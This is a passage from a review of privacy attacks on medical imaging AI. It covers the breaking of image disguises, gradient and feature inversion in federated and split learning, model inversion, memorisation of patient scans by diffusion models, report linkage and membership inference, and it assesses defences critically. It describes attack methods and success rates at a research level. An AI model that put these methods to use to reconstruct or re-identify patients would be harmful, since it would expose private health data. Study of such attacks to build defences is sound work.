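The fall in macro F1 may also be weak evidence about the images, because the examiner could simply have started to favour one answer. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has a macro F1 of about 0.33 when the two classes are equally common.

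An attack can fail because the disguise hides the information or because the attack or the way researchers measured it was flawed. A result that gets worse with more data makes a flaw more likely. Since nobody knows what caused the failure, a hospital can't tell whether the same disguise would protect its own scans. NeuraCrypt had also resisted its designers' attacks before outsiders matched every image in the challenge.

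Rojas and colleagues call disguising "already a practical solution" for several kinds of medical AI, yet they list stronger attackers and a theoretical explanation as future work. Their results support the claim on usefulness and speed, but not on security. They also rank the matrix method best for resistance to reconstruction, although they report no comparable attacks on AES or NeuraCrypt.

Other schemes have had similarly little testing. In *AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing*, Amin, Hasan and colleagues (2025) scrambled brain MRI scans and microscope images of lung and colon tissue by moving pixels, inverting their brightness and swapping colours. Their model reached 94% validation accuracy on both sets of scrambled images. On unscrambled brain scans, two standard networks reached 93% and 96%. Their only evidence that nobody could restore the images was two simple attacks and pictures of the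 results.

### Learning the diagnosis without restoring the picture

The examiner did no better than chance on the restored breast images, but a model trained directly on the disguised images scored only about 10% below one trained on the originals. The disguised images therefore still contained diagnostic information that the restoration test did not detect.

The reasoning applies to any disguise that lets a model learn a diagnosis. If the model can classify a new patient better than chance from the disguised image alone, that image must contain information about the diagnosis. The cloud company has both the model and the disguised images, so it can obtain a prediction for every patient.

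The cloud company may not need the model for the images used in training. In the classification tests, Rojas and colleagues left the class labels unchanged, so under their protocol the company receives the diagnosis along with each disguised image. In segmentation, they alter the outline of the polyp or wound only if the disguise moves parts of the image around. Otherwise the company receives the outline as the doctor drew it.

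Defenders of disguising can reply that the labels need not mean anything to the company. Sharma and Chen replace the class names with numbers without revealing what they stand for. The company can then train a model to separate class 0 from class 1, while only the hospital, which holds the key, knows which class is cancer. The company could see that record 4,017 belongs to class 1 without knowing whether that means Anna has cancer.

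This is a sensible precaution that takes almost no effort, but it protects less than it seems to. Even the weak attacker in the evaluation by Rojas and colleagues knows what the model is for. If there are only two classes, the company needs to know just one patient's diagnosis to work out what both numbers mean. Even without that diagnosis, it can see which patients have the same condition.

This reply does not apply to NeuraCrypt, because it publishes the diagnoses openly. *Bit-ViP* (Tanwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also protects the image but not the labels, and says that labels and metadata may allow further inferences. Its disguise, tested on video images of human activities, is meant only to prevent exact or nearly exact recovery of the picture. The paper does not consider attackers who generate a plausible image from the disguised one.

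The argument from usefulness proves that the diagnosis leaks, but not that an attacker can restore the picture or identify the patient. In the idealised scheme of Yala and colleagues, the hospital would swap Anna's X-ray for a random one with the same diagnosis. A model could still learn from the replacement, but an outsider would learn nothing about Anna except the diagnosis.

Carlini and colleagues proved that such a scheme would be self-defeating. To swap sick patients only for other sick patients, the encoder must be able to distinguish them from healthy ones. They showed that someone with access to such an encoder could diagnose new images almost perfectly after seeing two labelled examples, which would leave little reason to train a model. The proof covers only encoders that meet the ideal exactly, so it does not establish how much information an encoder that comes close must leak.

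A practical disguise can't depend on knowing the diagnosis in advance, so it has to preserve features that might be useful for many diagnoses. The secret matrices, for example, preserve differences between blocks whether those differences come from a tumour, the patient's sex or the shape of the ribs. A disguised image could therefore reveal characteristics that the hospital never labelled and the model was never meant to learn.

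## Can shared features and gradients be turned back into scans?

An attacker can sometimes turn gradients or features back into recognisable images, but mostly under favourable conditions, such as when updates are computed from very few images. Even when reconstruction fails, other attacks can still reveal private information. In a study of four hospitals, one attack recovered little more than the outline of a head, but another identified with high accuracy which scans each hospital had trained on.

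### What the hospitals send

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to every hospital, and each hospital trains its copy on its own scans. The hospitals send back their updates (the changes to the parameters), and the server averages them into a new model. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the privacy risk to this repeated sharing.

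Split learning divides a neural network between a hospital and a server. The hospital runs the first layers on a scan and sends their output, called features, to the server, which runs the later layers. Training requires comparing the network's final output with the correct diagnosis. If the server does this, the hospital must send it the diagnoses too. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, points out this risk. Some designs keep the diagnoses at the hospital by running the last layers there.

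The usual attacker in both settings is an honest-but-curious server, the counterpart of the cloud company in image disguising.

Concern about such attacks has affected a real project, described in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the updates might expose sensitive information, and the project ended without an extension. The project used tables of patient data rather than images, and the regulator was assessing the risk of an attack, not responding to one.

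### Searching for the image behind a gradient

A small example shows why a gradient can contain an image. Suppose one unit in a network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant. The gradient for each weight is the pixel's value times an error signal, and the gradient for the constant is the error signal alone. If an image has two pixels with values 3 and 5 and the error signal is 2, the gradients are 6, 10 and 2. Dividing the first two by the third recovers the pixel values, 3 and 5.

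If the batch also includes a second patient, with pixels 7 and 1 and an error signal of 1, the averaged gradients are 6.5, 5.5 and 1.5. The same division then gives about 4.3 and 3.7, a blend of the two patients that matches neither.

Simple division doesn't work on most deep networks, so attackers search instead. Gradient inversion looks for the image *x* that minimises

D( gradient(*x*), *g* )

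where *g* is the gradient the attacker observed and D measures how different two gradients are. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the pixels until the two gradients are as close as possible. Zhu and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, and Valadi and colleagues observe that its core has hardly changed since.

Even a reconstructed image whose gradient matches the shared one perfectly may still be wrong, because many images can produce nearly the same gradient. Larger batches make reconstruction harder because each gradient combines data from more patients. Local training, in which a hospital works through many batches before sending an update, also makes it harder, because the server receives only the total change and an attacker there has to estimate the steps in between. *Aegis* (2026), which proposes a defence for medical federated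 learning, reports that these attacks become much less successful with large batches, several passes through the data and realistic dataset sizes.

Prior knowledge helps the attacker by ruling out images that don't look like scans. It may come from a generator trained on similar images, or from statistics that hospitals send with their updates. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the values passing through them. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) argues that these averages are especially revealing in medicine, because the scans in one dataset look so alike.

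### An attack that knows what scans look like

In *GradInvDiff*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, Wang, Gan and colleagues gave the attacker a diffusion model trained on public medical images. A diffusion model generates an image by starting with noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the attack also adjusted the image to bring its gradient closer to the one from the hospital.

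The experiments used chest X-rays at 224 × 224 pixels, and blood cell images and liver CT slices at 64 × 64. The hospital's model was either LeNet, a small older network, or the larger ResNet18. In the main tests, each gradient came from a single image.

| Images | Network | PSNR | SSIM | Best SSIM of four earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | LeNet | 21.3 | 0.716 | 0.791 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet18 | 16.4 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
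| Blood cells | LeNet | 20.7 | 0.633 | 0.648 |
| Blood cells | ResNet18 | 17.8 | 0.578 | 0.539 |
| Liver CT | LeNet | 23.6 | 0.816 | 0.645 |
| Liver CT | ResNet18 | 20.7 | 0.711 | 0.426 |

The new attack was clearly better on liver CT. On chest X-rays, an earlier attack had a higher SSIM, but the new one did better in every comparison on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how similar two images look. Wang and colleagues attribute the mixed result to a known trade-off between realistic appearance and pixel accuracy.

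That trade-off matters for privacy because a realistic scan may still be wrong about the patient. The attack relies heavily on the gradient in the early steps, which form the outlines, and reduces the gradient's influence to zero by the end, so much of the fine detail may come from patterns the generator learned from typical scans. The generator might smooth away a small nodule in Anna's X-ray, or add one to the X-ray of a patient who has none.

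Wang and colleagues say the attack recovers diagnostically critical details, but their evidence is example pictures and similarity scores. They did not have a radiologist or a diagnostic model assess the reconstructions. They also don't say which public images the generator was trained on, so it is hard to judge how closely those images resembled the targets.

On blood cell images with ResNet18, SSIM fell from 0.578 for one image to 0.499 for a batch of four and 0.390 for a batch of eight, so their description of the attack as stable with larger batches seems overstated. They did not report this test for X-rays or CT.

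### Why the studies disagree

Valadi and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They gave the attacker the correct labels, gradients from single images and a stronger version of the standard search, but no generator. The targets were everyday photographs. Only one of five modern image classifiers leaked a partly recognisable picture at 224 × 224 pixels, and with a batch of two images its reconstructions were close to noise.

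They also tested how much a good starting guess could help by starting the attack from the true image with varying amounts of noise added, instead of from random noise. In these tests on tiny pictures, the final image was only as good as the starting guess for three of the five networks. A generator might therefore produce a convincing picture from such a network without extracting much about the patient.

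ResNet18 leaked recognisable images when its normalisation layers came before certain other operations, but resisted reconstruction when they came after. Such small design choices mean a hospital can't judge its risk from the name of the network alone. The comparisons between networks are less certain because each setting had only one target, except for a ResNet18 test with batches of 16 images.

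Valadi and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers with generators from their conclusions. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution images, which resemble the setups they found vulnerable. Their study is therefore compatible with that of Wang and colleagues.

In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked vision transformers, a modern type of network, that hospitals or other clients had adapted using low-rank adaptation. In this method, the client freezes the original network and trains only small additional matrices. In their test, this cut the number of values in the gradient from about 21 million to 3.5 million, which might be expected to improve privacy.

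A transformer cuts an image into patches and uses numbers called positional embeddings to keep track of where each patch belongs. When these embeddings were frozen, attacks often recovered the patches in the wrong places. Badiya and colleagues let the server require trainable positional embeddings in every layer, so that the embeddings' gradients revealed where the patches belonged. The attacker also had a generator trained on similar images. For single 32 × 32 images, the change to the embeddings raised SSIM from 0.34 to 0.79.

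They call this server honest-but-curious because the new design works as intended and slightly improves accuracy, from 97.7% to 97.8% on the small pictures. That stretches the term, since a server that picks a design because it leaks does more than study what it receives. The clients would still have no reason to notice.

| Study | Images | Attacker's advantages | Single image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
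| Wang and colleagues | Medical | Generator trained on medical images | SSIM 0.47–0.82 | 0.39–0.52 for a batch of 8 blood cell images |
| Valadi and colleagues | Everyday photographs | Known labels, no generator | One of five modern classifiers leaked partly | Near noise for a batch of 2 |
| Badiya and colleagues | Small pictures, faces, cars | Generator and control of the model's design | SSIM 0.59–0.79 | 0.63 for 4 small pictures, 0.24 for 16 |

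Differences in the attacker's prior knowledge and in model design probably explain most of the disagreement between the studies. In all three, reconstruction was harder when each update covered more images. In the study by Badiya and colleagues, reconstructions reached an SSIM of only 0.22 to 0.24 when each client trained on 16 images over several steps before sending its update.

The SSIM values are a poor guide to which pictures people would recognise. In the tests by Valadi and colleagues, a small picture with an SSIM of 0.054 kept recognisable content, while a larger one with 0.343 showed only traces of colour.

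### Adding noise where it counts

A hospital can add random noise to its gradients before sharing them. Enough noise stops Badiya and colleagues' attack: the SSIM of the reconstructed images fell from 0.79 to 0.31 with a little noise and to 0.03 with ten times as much. Limiting the size of the gradient without adding noise only lowered SSIM to 0.77. But noise strong enough to prevent reconstruction also makes the model less accurate. Formal privacy guarantees require calibrating the noise with differential privacy.

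Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by varying the amount of noise across each image. In their shadow defence, each hospital runs a simulated attack on its own images to find the areas that are easiest to reconstruct. Before training, the hospital adds more noise to those areas and less to the areas the model uses to detect disease.

They tested it with nine simulated clients on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. This table shows the chest X-ray results against an attacker with a generator. F1 measures how well the model still classifies the images.

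| Defence | F1 | SSIM of reconstructions | PSNR of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 0.486 | 15.1 |
| Differential privacy noise | 0.860 | 0.464 | 15.0 |
| Limiting gradient size | 0.848 | 0.440 | 14.4 |
| Shadow defence | 0.967 | 0.286 | 11.4 |

On the retinal photographs, the shadow defence lowered SSIM from 0.411 to 0.245 and F1 from 0.870 to 0.861. Against an attacker without a generator, it lowered SSIM on the chest X-rays from 0.531 to 0.384 but left PSNR at about 17, so PSNR alone would not have shown that the defence had any effect.

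It is less clear how much patient information there was to protect. Jiang and colleagues also checked whether each reconstruction looked more like the patient's image or the dataset's average image. This check is useful because chest X-rays look so similar that a generic one can get a respectable score. For the client with a single image, which should be the easiest target, reconstructions under nearly all the defences looked more like the average. Even the weaker defences may therefore have left the attacker with little more than a generic scan.

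### Four hospitals and a brain scan model

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, attacked a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. Doctors could use such a model to plan radiotherapy without exposing the patient to radiation from a real CT scan. The study used scans from 102 patients at five centres. Four centres, with a total of 79 patients, took part in the training, and the fifth provided external test data.

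The gradient attack was the original 2019 method without a generator. Raggio and colleagues made the attack easier by computing each gradient from one slice instead of the usual eight. It recovered the rough shape of the head but no identifiable anatomy. SSIM was 0.16 and PSNR was 11 decibels. The abstract presents these as upper limits, but the main text gives them as averages, with spreads of 0.05 for SSIM and 2 decibels for PSNR, so some reconstructions presumably scored slightly higher.

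Raggio and colleagues call this an upper bound on the risk because the batch was small, but it is at best an upper bound for this one attack. When Wang and colleagues ran the same method on their own images, SSIM was between 0.01 and 0.19, while their newer attack reached 0.47 to 0.82. Nobody has shown that the newer attack would work on the brain scan model, which does a different task, but the weaker attack's failure on that model is little evidence that a stronger one would fail.

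The second attack was membership inference. The server took a candidate pair of MRI and CT scans, computed the gradient they would produce, and checked whether it pointed in a similar direction to each hospital's update. The update from a hospital that had trained on those scans should match more closely than the others. The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 across the four hospitals.

The attacker needed the original scans, so the attack would not reveal a stranger's anatomy, but it could reveal where someone had been a patient. Raggio and colleagues do not say whether the non-members were patients of the same hospital as the members. If they came from other hospitals, which used different scanners and settings, the attack could have done well partly by detecting those differences.

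The study also covered sabotage, in which one hospital trains on corrupted data. When a hospital replaced its scans entirely with noise, averaging the hospitals' updates could ruin the shared model. Taking the median instead mostly fixed this.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, then one hospital adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 4, 7 and 1. After adding and subtracting their secret numbers, they might send 74, −13 and −49. Each value looks random, but the total is still 12 because the secret numbers cancel out.

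With this defence, the AUC of the membership attack fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at the four hospitals, and the quality of the synthetic CT scans hardly changed. Guo and colleagues say encryption-based defences have prohibitive overhead for large models, but Raggio and colleagues measured no added overhead with four hospitals. They expect the overhead to rise as more hospitals join.

They call all four AUC values near-random, which fits three of them. The fourth, 0.23, means that a randomly chosen member scored higher than a randomly chosen non-member only 23% of the time. An attacker who knew this could reverse every answer and get an AUC of 0.77, so an AUC far below 0.5 is not a sign of especially strong privacy.

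The AUC of 0.23 could still be due to chance, since that hospital had only 15 patients and small samples can give extreme values. Raggio and colleagues do not state what the attack compared the scans with once secure aggregation had hidden the individual updates. If it used the masked updates, it compared every scan with the same set of random-looking numbers, and a chance resemblance could have pushed many scores in the same direction. Repeating the test with new random numbers would help settle this, because the AUC should average about 0.5 if the result was chance and stay well below that if the attack had picked up a real signal. The paper gives only one value for each hospital.

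Secure aggregation doesn't remove information from the sum. In the simplest case, adding the gradients of four hospitals with one image each is equivalent to computing the gradient of a batch of four. Consistent with this, the attack by Badiya and colleagues reached an SSIM of 0.59 on the sum from four clients with one image each and 0.63 on a single client's batch of four. With 16 images in total, it reached 0.25 on the sum and 0.24 on the single batch. Secure aggregation therefore protects against reconstruction about as much as a larger batch does, which is little if only a few hospitals contribute a few images each.

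Secure aggregation also conflicts with the defence against sabotage, because it is designed to hide the individual updates and the server needs to see them to take their median. Raggio and colleagues describe the two defences as complementary but tested them separately.

### Turning features back into images

Feature inversion is the equivalent attack on split learning. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) distinguishes searching for an image that produces the observed features, much as in gradient inversion, from training a second network to convert features directly into images. The second approach needs images paired with their features, though perhaps not many. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) reports faithful reconstructions from several common networks after training on few pairs.

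Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026), in *DiffusedSplitFed*, tested this kind of attack on medical images. They combined split and federated learning among five simulated clients, which outlined structures in photographs of skin lesions, images of embryos and ultrasound scans taken during labour. Each client kept the first and last layers. Their defence adds noise to the features and passes them through a small network designed to keep the information needed for the task.

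The researchers trained separate attacker networks for the protected and unprotected features, each on features paired with the original images. They compared the full defence with two simpler versions, for which they report a single set of attack results. The last two columns give the accuracy of the outlines, measured as the area each shares with the correct outline divided by the total area the two cover.

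| Images | SSIM, no defence | SSIM, full version | SSIM, simpler versions | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, simplest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.845 | 0.812 | 0.692 | 0.887 | 0.903 |
| Embryos | 0.762 | 0.615 | 0.537 | 0.887 | 0.898 |
| Ultrasound | 0.754 | 0.690 | 0.682 | 0.878 | 0.886 |

Unprotected features leak a lot about the image. The simplest version of the defence protected better than the full one and made the outlines slightly more accurate. The full version may also create a new leak, because during training it mixes a noisy encoding of the correct outline into the features it sends. Shiranthika and Saeedi tested only whether images could be reconstructed, not whether outlines could be recovered.

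The protection is modest in absolute terms. This study counts an SSIM of 0.69 as a successful defence, while Wang and colleagues present 0.47 on chest X-rays as a successful attack. The scores are not directly comparable because the images differ, but neither study establishes a score below which a patient is safe.

Shiranthika and Saeedi acknowledge that their attackers used only features saved during the first of ten rounds of training, whereas a real server would receive features from the same patients in every round. They also acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attackers who know the defence's parameters or how it adds noise, and that the method has no formal privacy guarantee. The results therefore support the claim that the defence hinders a server early in training, but do not show how well it would work against a server that used features from every round or knew how the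 defence worked.

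## Can a trained model give back its training images?

Models that generate images sometimes produce close copies of the scans they trained on. There is much less evidence that anyone can recover training scans from a model that only makes diagnoses. Studies of both kinds of model use the words "reconstructed" and "re-identified" for findings with very different consequences for patients.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on thousands of chest X-rays, including Anna's, and an outsider extracts an image from it. The image might be a typical X-ray of a lung nodule, which reveals nothing about Anna, or a close copy of her own X-ray. It might also be a synthetic X-ray that copies no single image, but that a patient-matching network links to her because the ribs have the same shape. A copy or a correct match would expose Anna, but matching networks make mistakes, so a match is good evidence of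 a leak only if the network rarely matches X-rays of unrelated patients.

### Working backwards from a diagnosis

A diagnostic model turns an image into a few scores, such as 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.1 for a collapsed lung. In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover an image from its scores. The attacker adjusts a trial image until the model gives it those scores, much as gradient inversion adjusts one until the gradients match. But many images produce the same scores. A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 values, and a dozen scores can't determine them all, so most of the picture has to come from what the attacker already knows about such images.

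*Medical Data Under Shadow Attacks via Hybrid Model Inversion* (Azhar, Thielen and Langlotz, 2025) presents an attack of this kind called MEDUSA. The attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters, and trains a stand-in on similar images. A second network then learns to turn scores into images. To reconstruct a scan, the attacker needs the scores the real model gave that scan. The test scans were not in the training data, so the results apply to patients whose scores leak and provide little evidence about patients whose scans trained the model.

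Across six kinds of medical image, the mean SSIM was 0.629, compared with 0.505 for a search without the second network. Chest X-rays scored highest, at 0.697. The conditions favoured the attack, because the real model and the stand-in each trained on half of the same dataset. Azhar and colleagues expect worse results when the two sets of scans come from different hospitals or scanners.

It is also unclear how much of the similarity comes from the patient, because the search starts from an average of other people's images with similar scores. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, this starting point led to an SSIM of 0.695, while random pixels led to 0.248. One defence, blending a patient's scores with those of similar patients, cut the mean SSIM to 0.236, but blending in too many patients raised the similarity again. Azhar and colleagues attribute this rise to the pictures approaching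 the average for their class.

Classifiers trained on the reconstructions alone had a mean AUC of 0.467, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.891 for classifiers trained on real images. The reconstructions may have lost the signs of disease, or classifiers trained on blurry images may have failed on sharp ones. The attacker hardly needs the image for a diagnosis, because the scores already give one.

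*Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attack that tries to recover training images using only the parameters of a fine-tuned foundation model. A fine-tuned model is one that a developer has trained further for a particular task. The attack first estimates the embeddings of the training images and then tries to turn those embeddings into pictures. Earlier researchers had done this with everyday images.

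The study tested sixteen models, twelve of them specialised for medicine, on seven datasets of X-rays, pathology images and eye images. On average, the attack recovered embeddings of X-rays more successfully than those of pathology or eye images. But it produced no recognisable pictures in any of the three domains, and the study rates the current risk as low.

That is reassuring about pictures but less so about embeddings, since the brain scan experiments found that embeddings alone can reveal a patient's identity or sex. The study's best defence was linear probing, which consistently stopped the whole attack. In linear probing, the developer leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a single layer on top of it. The study describes this defence as "future-proof", but a test of existing attacks cannot show that it will stop future ones.

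A model can also memorise an image without anyone being able to recover it. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized* (ICML 2026), Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a particular image was in the training data. They measured memorisation as the difference between the two models' errors on that image, and found it in every combination of model and dataset they tested.

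Memorisation depended on how distinctive an image looked as well as how rare its class was, so images from the rarest class were not the most memorised. On a dataset with equally common classes, converting images to greyscale raised the memorisation score from 0.004 to 0.480. A patient with an ordinary diagnosis but an unusual-looking scan may therefore be more exposed than the diagnosis suggests. This kind of memorisation mainly helps an attacker who already has the scan and wants to know whether it was in the training data.

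### When an image generator copies a patient

Copying is easier to demonstrate with an image generator, since its output is already a picture. Developers train diffusion models by adding noise to real images and teaching a network to restore them. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) explains that this encourages copying because, if the network is large enough, the best solution to this task can be to reproduce the training images without learning what scans look like in general.

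In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted over a thousand training images from leading diffusion models, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026). *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) reports that in early tests on medical images, models trained on a small set of angiography images, which show blood vessels, leaked 59% of those images, while models trained on a larger set of knee MRI scans leaked 33%.

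Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, tested diffusion models that generate CT, MRI and X-ray images without captions. They identified about 37.2% of the patient data as memorised and 68.7% of the synthetic images as copies. The second figure can be higher because many synthetic images may copy the same scan. The diffusion models memorised more patient data than two older types of generator, but they also made better images. Scardace and colleagues point out that the older generators also copied patient images, and that these copies were harder to recognise because the image quality was poorer.

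Developers can reduce copying by using more training images, a smaller network or random alterations to the images during training. Training for too long and repeated images and captions all increase copying, and even random captions can increase it.

All these percentages depend on what counts as a copy. Scardace and colleagues call a synthetic image an exact duplicate if every anatomical structure matches the original, even if the image is blurred. In a near-duplicate, the patient's anatomy is recognisable but some parts have changed. They treat everything else as unrelated.

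To compare detection methods, the researchers made a diffusion model memorise its 2,195 training images, which were slices from brain MRI scans. They did this by repeating images, training for a long time and giving each image a unique caption, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary model copies. Three experts sorted 8,780 pairs of real and synthetic images into the three categories and agreed almost perfectly. The table gives macro F1 scores for how well each method reproduced the experts' answers. The altered images had random flips, slight rotations and changes in contrast.

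| Detection method | Aligned images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 93.9% | 29.5% |
| Pixel distance | 81.6% | 31.1% |
| Method of Dar and colleagues | 28.9% | 28.6% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 84.8% | 81.4% |

SSIM did best on aligned images but found none of the exact duplicates among the altered ones. An auditor who relied on it could approve a generator that produces mirror images of patients' scans. DeepSSIM++, the method that Scardace and colleagues propose, is a network trained to predict the SSIM that two images would have after alignment. It had an advantage in this test because its training included the same kinds of alteration and used pairs drawn from the same pool of real images. It might do worse on another part of the body or another hospital's scans.

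Dar and colleagues' method scores low partly because it has no category for near-duplicates. But it also found fewer than 2% of the exact duplicates. If it missed copies in the original study too, the true figures could be higher than the reported 37.2% and 68.7%. Scardace and colleagues note that radiologists' assessments supported the original finding, so it seems well established that copies exist, though their number is uncertain.

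### Synthetic X-rays that match a real patient

In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) used a patient-matching network to look for leaks, including ones that are not copies, in eleven models that generate chest X-rays from written descriptions. For each of 2,000 descriptions in the training data, they generated ten images and compared each one with the real X-ray paired with that description. They kept the highest of the ten scores and counted anything above 0.85 as high risk.

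Depending on the model, 10% to 25% of the descriptions produced a high-risk match. Nine of the eleven models had average scores between 0.48 and 0.57. The network gave pairs of real X-rays from the same patient an average score of 0.59, so Dutt and colleagues conclude that an average synthetic image carries a re-identification risk similar to that of a real X-ray.

This conclusion seems too strong. The synthetic scores are the best of ten attempts, while the figure for real pairs appears to be an ordinary average. A score of 0.59 is also low for pairs from the same patient, which suggests that the network was not very good at recognising patients in this collection. The main results include no scores for X-rays of different patients with similar descriptions, which would show how often the network mistakes different patients for the same one.

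False matches could produce a rate of 10% to 25% without any memorisation. In the original test by Packhäuser and colleagues, the network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different patients. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one false match for about 17% of descriptions. This is only an illustration, because images made from the same description are not independent and a cut-off of 0.85 may be stricter than the one used in that test.

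Three large models adapted by training only small additional matrices produced the fewest high-risk matches, between 196 and 236 of the 2,000. Dutt and colleagues suggest that such models have less capacity to memorise. But these three also followed the written descriptions least closely. If a description mentions a pacemaker and the model leaves it out, the image will look less like the patient's X-ray whether or not the model has memorised anything.

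The same ambiguity affects Dutt and colleagues' finding that synthetic X-rays showing disease carry a higher risk than healthy ones. They believe the models memorised distinctive patients, but the descriptions of sick patients may just contain more detail for the generated image to reproduce. Every model produced at least one match with a score above 0.99, and someone would have to inspect those pairs to find out whether they are copies.

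### Filters that miss copies and reject strangers

A hospital could generate synthetic images and then discard any that resemble a training patient too closely. Koeken, Ziller and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Consistency*, tested such a filter on a chest X-ray generator. The filter, originally designed for ultrasound videos of the heart, is a network trained to recognise images of the same patient. It rejects any synthetic image whose similarity to a training image exceeds a threshold. One version works on the pixels and the other on a compressed form of the image.

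Koeken and colleagues first tried the filter on real X-rays, for which they knew the right answer.

| Real X-rays shown to the filter | Flagged, pixel version | Flagged, compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the training data, any match counts | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| Patients in the training data, only matches to the right patient count | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| Patients not in the training data | 84.3% | 76.8% |

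The filter flagged most new images of training patients, but it flagged images of people outside the training set almost as often, and the compressed version flagged them slightly more often. Many of the apparent successes matched an image to the wrong person.

In a separate test, the network distinguished same-patient pairs from other pairs almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9993, so the threshold was probably a large part of the problem. The filter's designers set it so that 5% of a group of validation images would exceed it. If the strangers' X-rays had resembled those images, the filter should have flagged about 5% of them, not 77% to 84%. Koeken and colleagues do not explain the gap.

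They then tried to produce near-copies on purpose by giving the generator exact captions from its training data. Of roughly 100,000 synthetic images, 8,656 matched the patient whose caption was used. The filter let 775 of these (9%) through, even though it also rejects most images of strangers. Many of the 775 looked very similar to the original X-ray. The true miss rate is uncertain because nobody checked all the synthetic images by eye for near-copies.

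The result also depended heavily on chance. Koeken and colleagues trained ten filters that differed only in their random starting point and ran them on the same 100,000 synthetic images. The paper contains conflicting figures for how often all ten agreed. In one place, they are 40% for the compressed version and 29% for the pixel version; in another, they are 13% and 32%. Either way, the filters disagreed about most of the images. All ten pixel filters picked the same patient as the closest match for only 110 images, and all ten compressed filters never picked the same patient. A hospital using one of these filters could therefore release an image that an otherwise identical filter would have rejected.

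### Linking an X-ray to its report

Linking a de-identified X-ray to its radiology report can reveal a diagnosis. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested this with eight public models that embed both images and text. The attacker must already have a collection of reports from the same patients, and uses the model to find the one that belongs to each X-ray, not to extract reports from the model itself.

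When searching a whole collection this way, the best model ranked the right report first for only 0.40% of X-rays. But an attacker can narrow the search using the sex, age band and X-ray view published with each image, if the reports come with the same details. The attacker can also act only on X-rays for which the best report scores far above the runner-up. The table shows how often the 100 most confident matches were correct for the best model, MedSigLIP-448, on the ReXGradient-160K collection.

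| What the attacker uses | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Model only | 2% |
| Sex, age band and view only | 25% |
| Model with sex, age band and view | 68% |
| The same, with the year of the X-ray | 99% |
| Model with sex, age band and view, searching all 123,100 studies | 37% |

Neither the model nor the published details worked well alone. When the attacker used both, the average success rate was a very poor guide to the risk for the 100 patients the attacker chose. Adding the year left a median of 24 candidate reports per X-ray, so even random guessing would have been right for about 20% of the chosen images.

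The 68% figure comes from a search of 24,587 studies and assumes that every published detail is correct and every report is present. It fell to 41% when each detail had a 5% chance of being wrong, and to 56% when the right report was missing for a quarter of the X-rays. The attacker could not easily spot the missing reports, because the model's confidence was almost useless for telling whether the right report was present. The risk also varied between collections, with 29% of the 1,000 most confident matches correct on ReXGradient-160K, 15% on MIMIC-CXR and 6% on CheXpert Plus.

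Some of these matches may come from memorization. MedSigLIP-448 and another of the models had been trained on MIMIC-CXR data, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could not determine whether the models had memorized particular pairs or learned more generally how reports describe X-rays. Either would be a problem for a hospital deciding what to publish.

Rewriting the reports gave little protection. After each of six kinds of editing or rewording, 23% to 36% of the 1,000 most confident matches on ReXGradient-160K were still correct. Replacing each report with a template that listed only 14 possible findings cut this to 2%, but also removed details that doctors need, such as which side of the chest was affected and how severe the problem was.

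## Can someone tell whether a patient's scan was used in training?

An attacker can sometimes tell, but in the published attacks they must already have the scan. These attacks identify some patients almost without error and fail on many others. The number of exposed patients depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice, because someone who has a patient's scan may already know most of what the attack could reveal.

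### When membership gives away a diagnosis

Knowing that a scan was in the training data may reveal little about the patient if the model was trained on a broad population, as the computer scientist Ben Glocker explains in an article by Ruth Ntumba for Imperial College London. The risk is greater if the model was trained only on people with one disease.

Glocker's example is a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in the training data would have cancer, so learning that someone's blood test was used would reveal the diagnosis, even though the test itself may not. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a news release from the Technical University of Munich, uses the same example but says only that the person is more likely to have cancer. It also describes a hypothetical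 patient who recovers from cancer and applies for supplementary insurance years later. The insurer has learned that the patient's data was used to train a tumour model, and it charges more without saying why.

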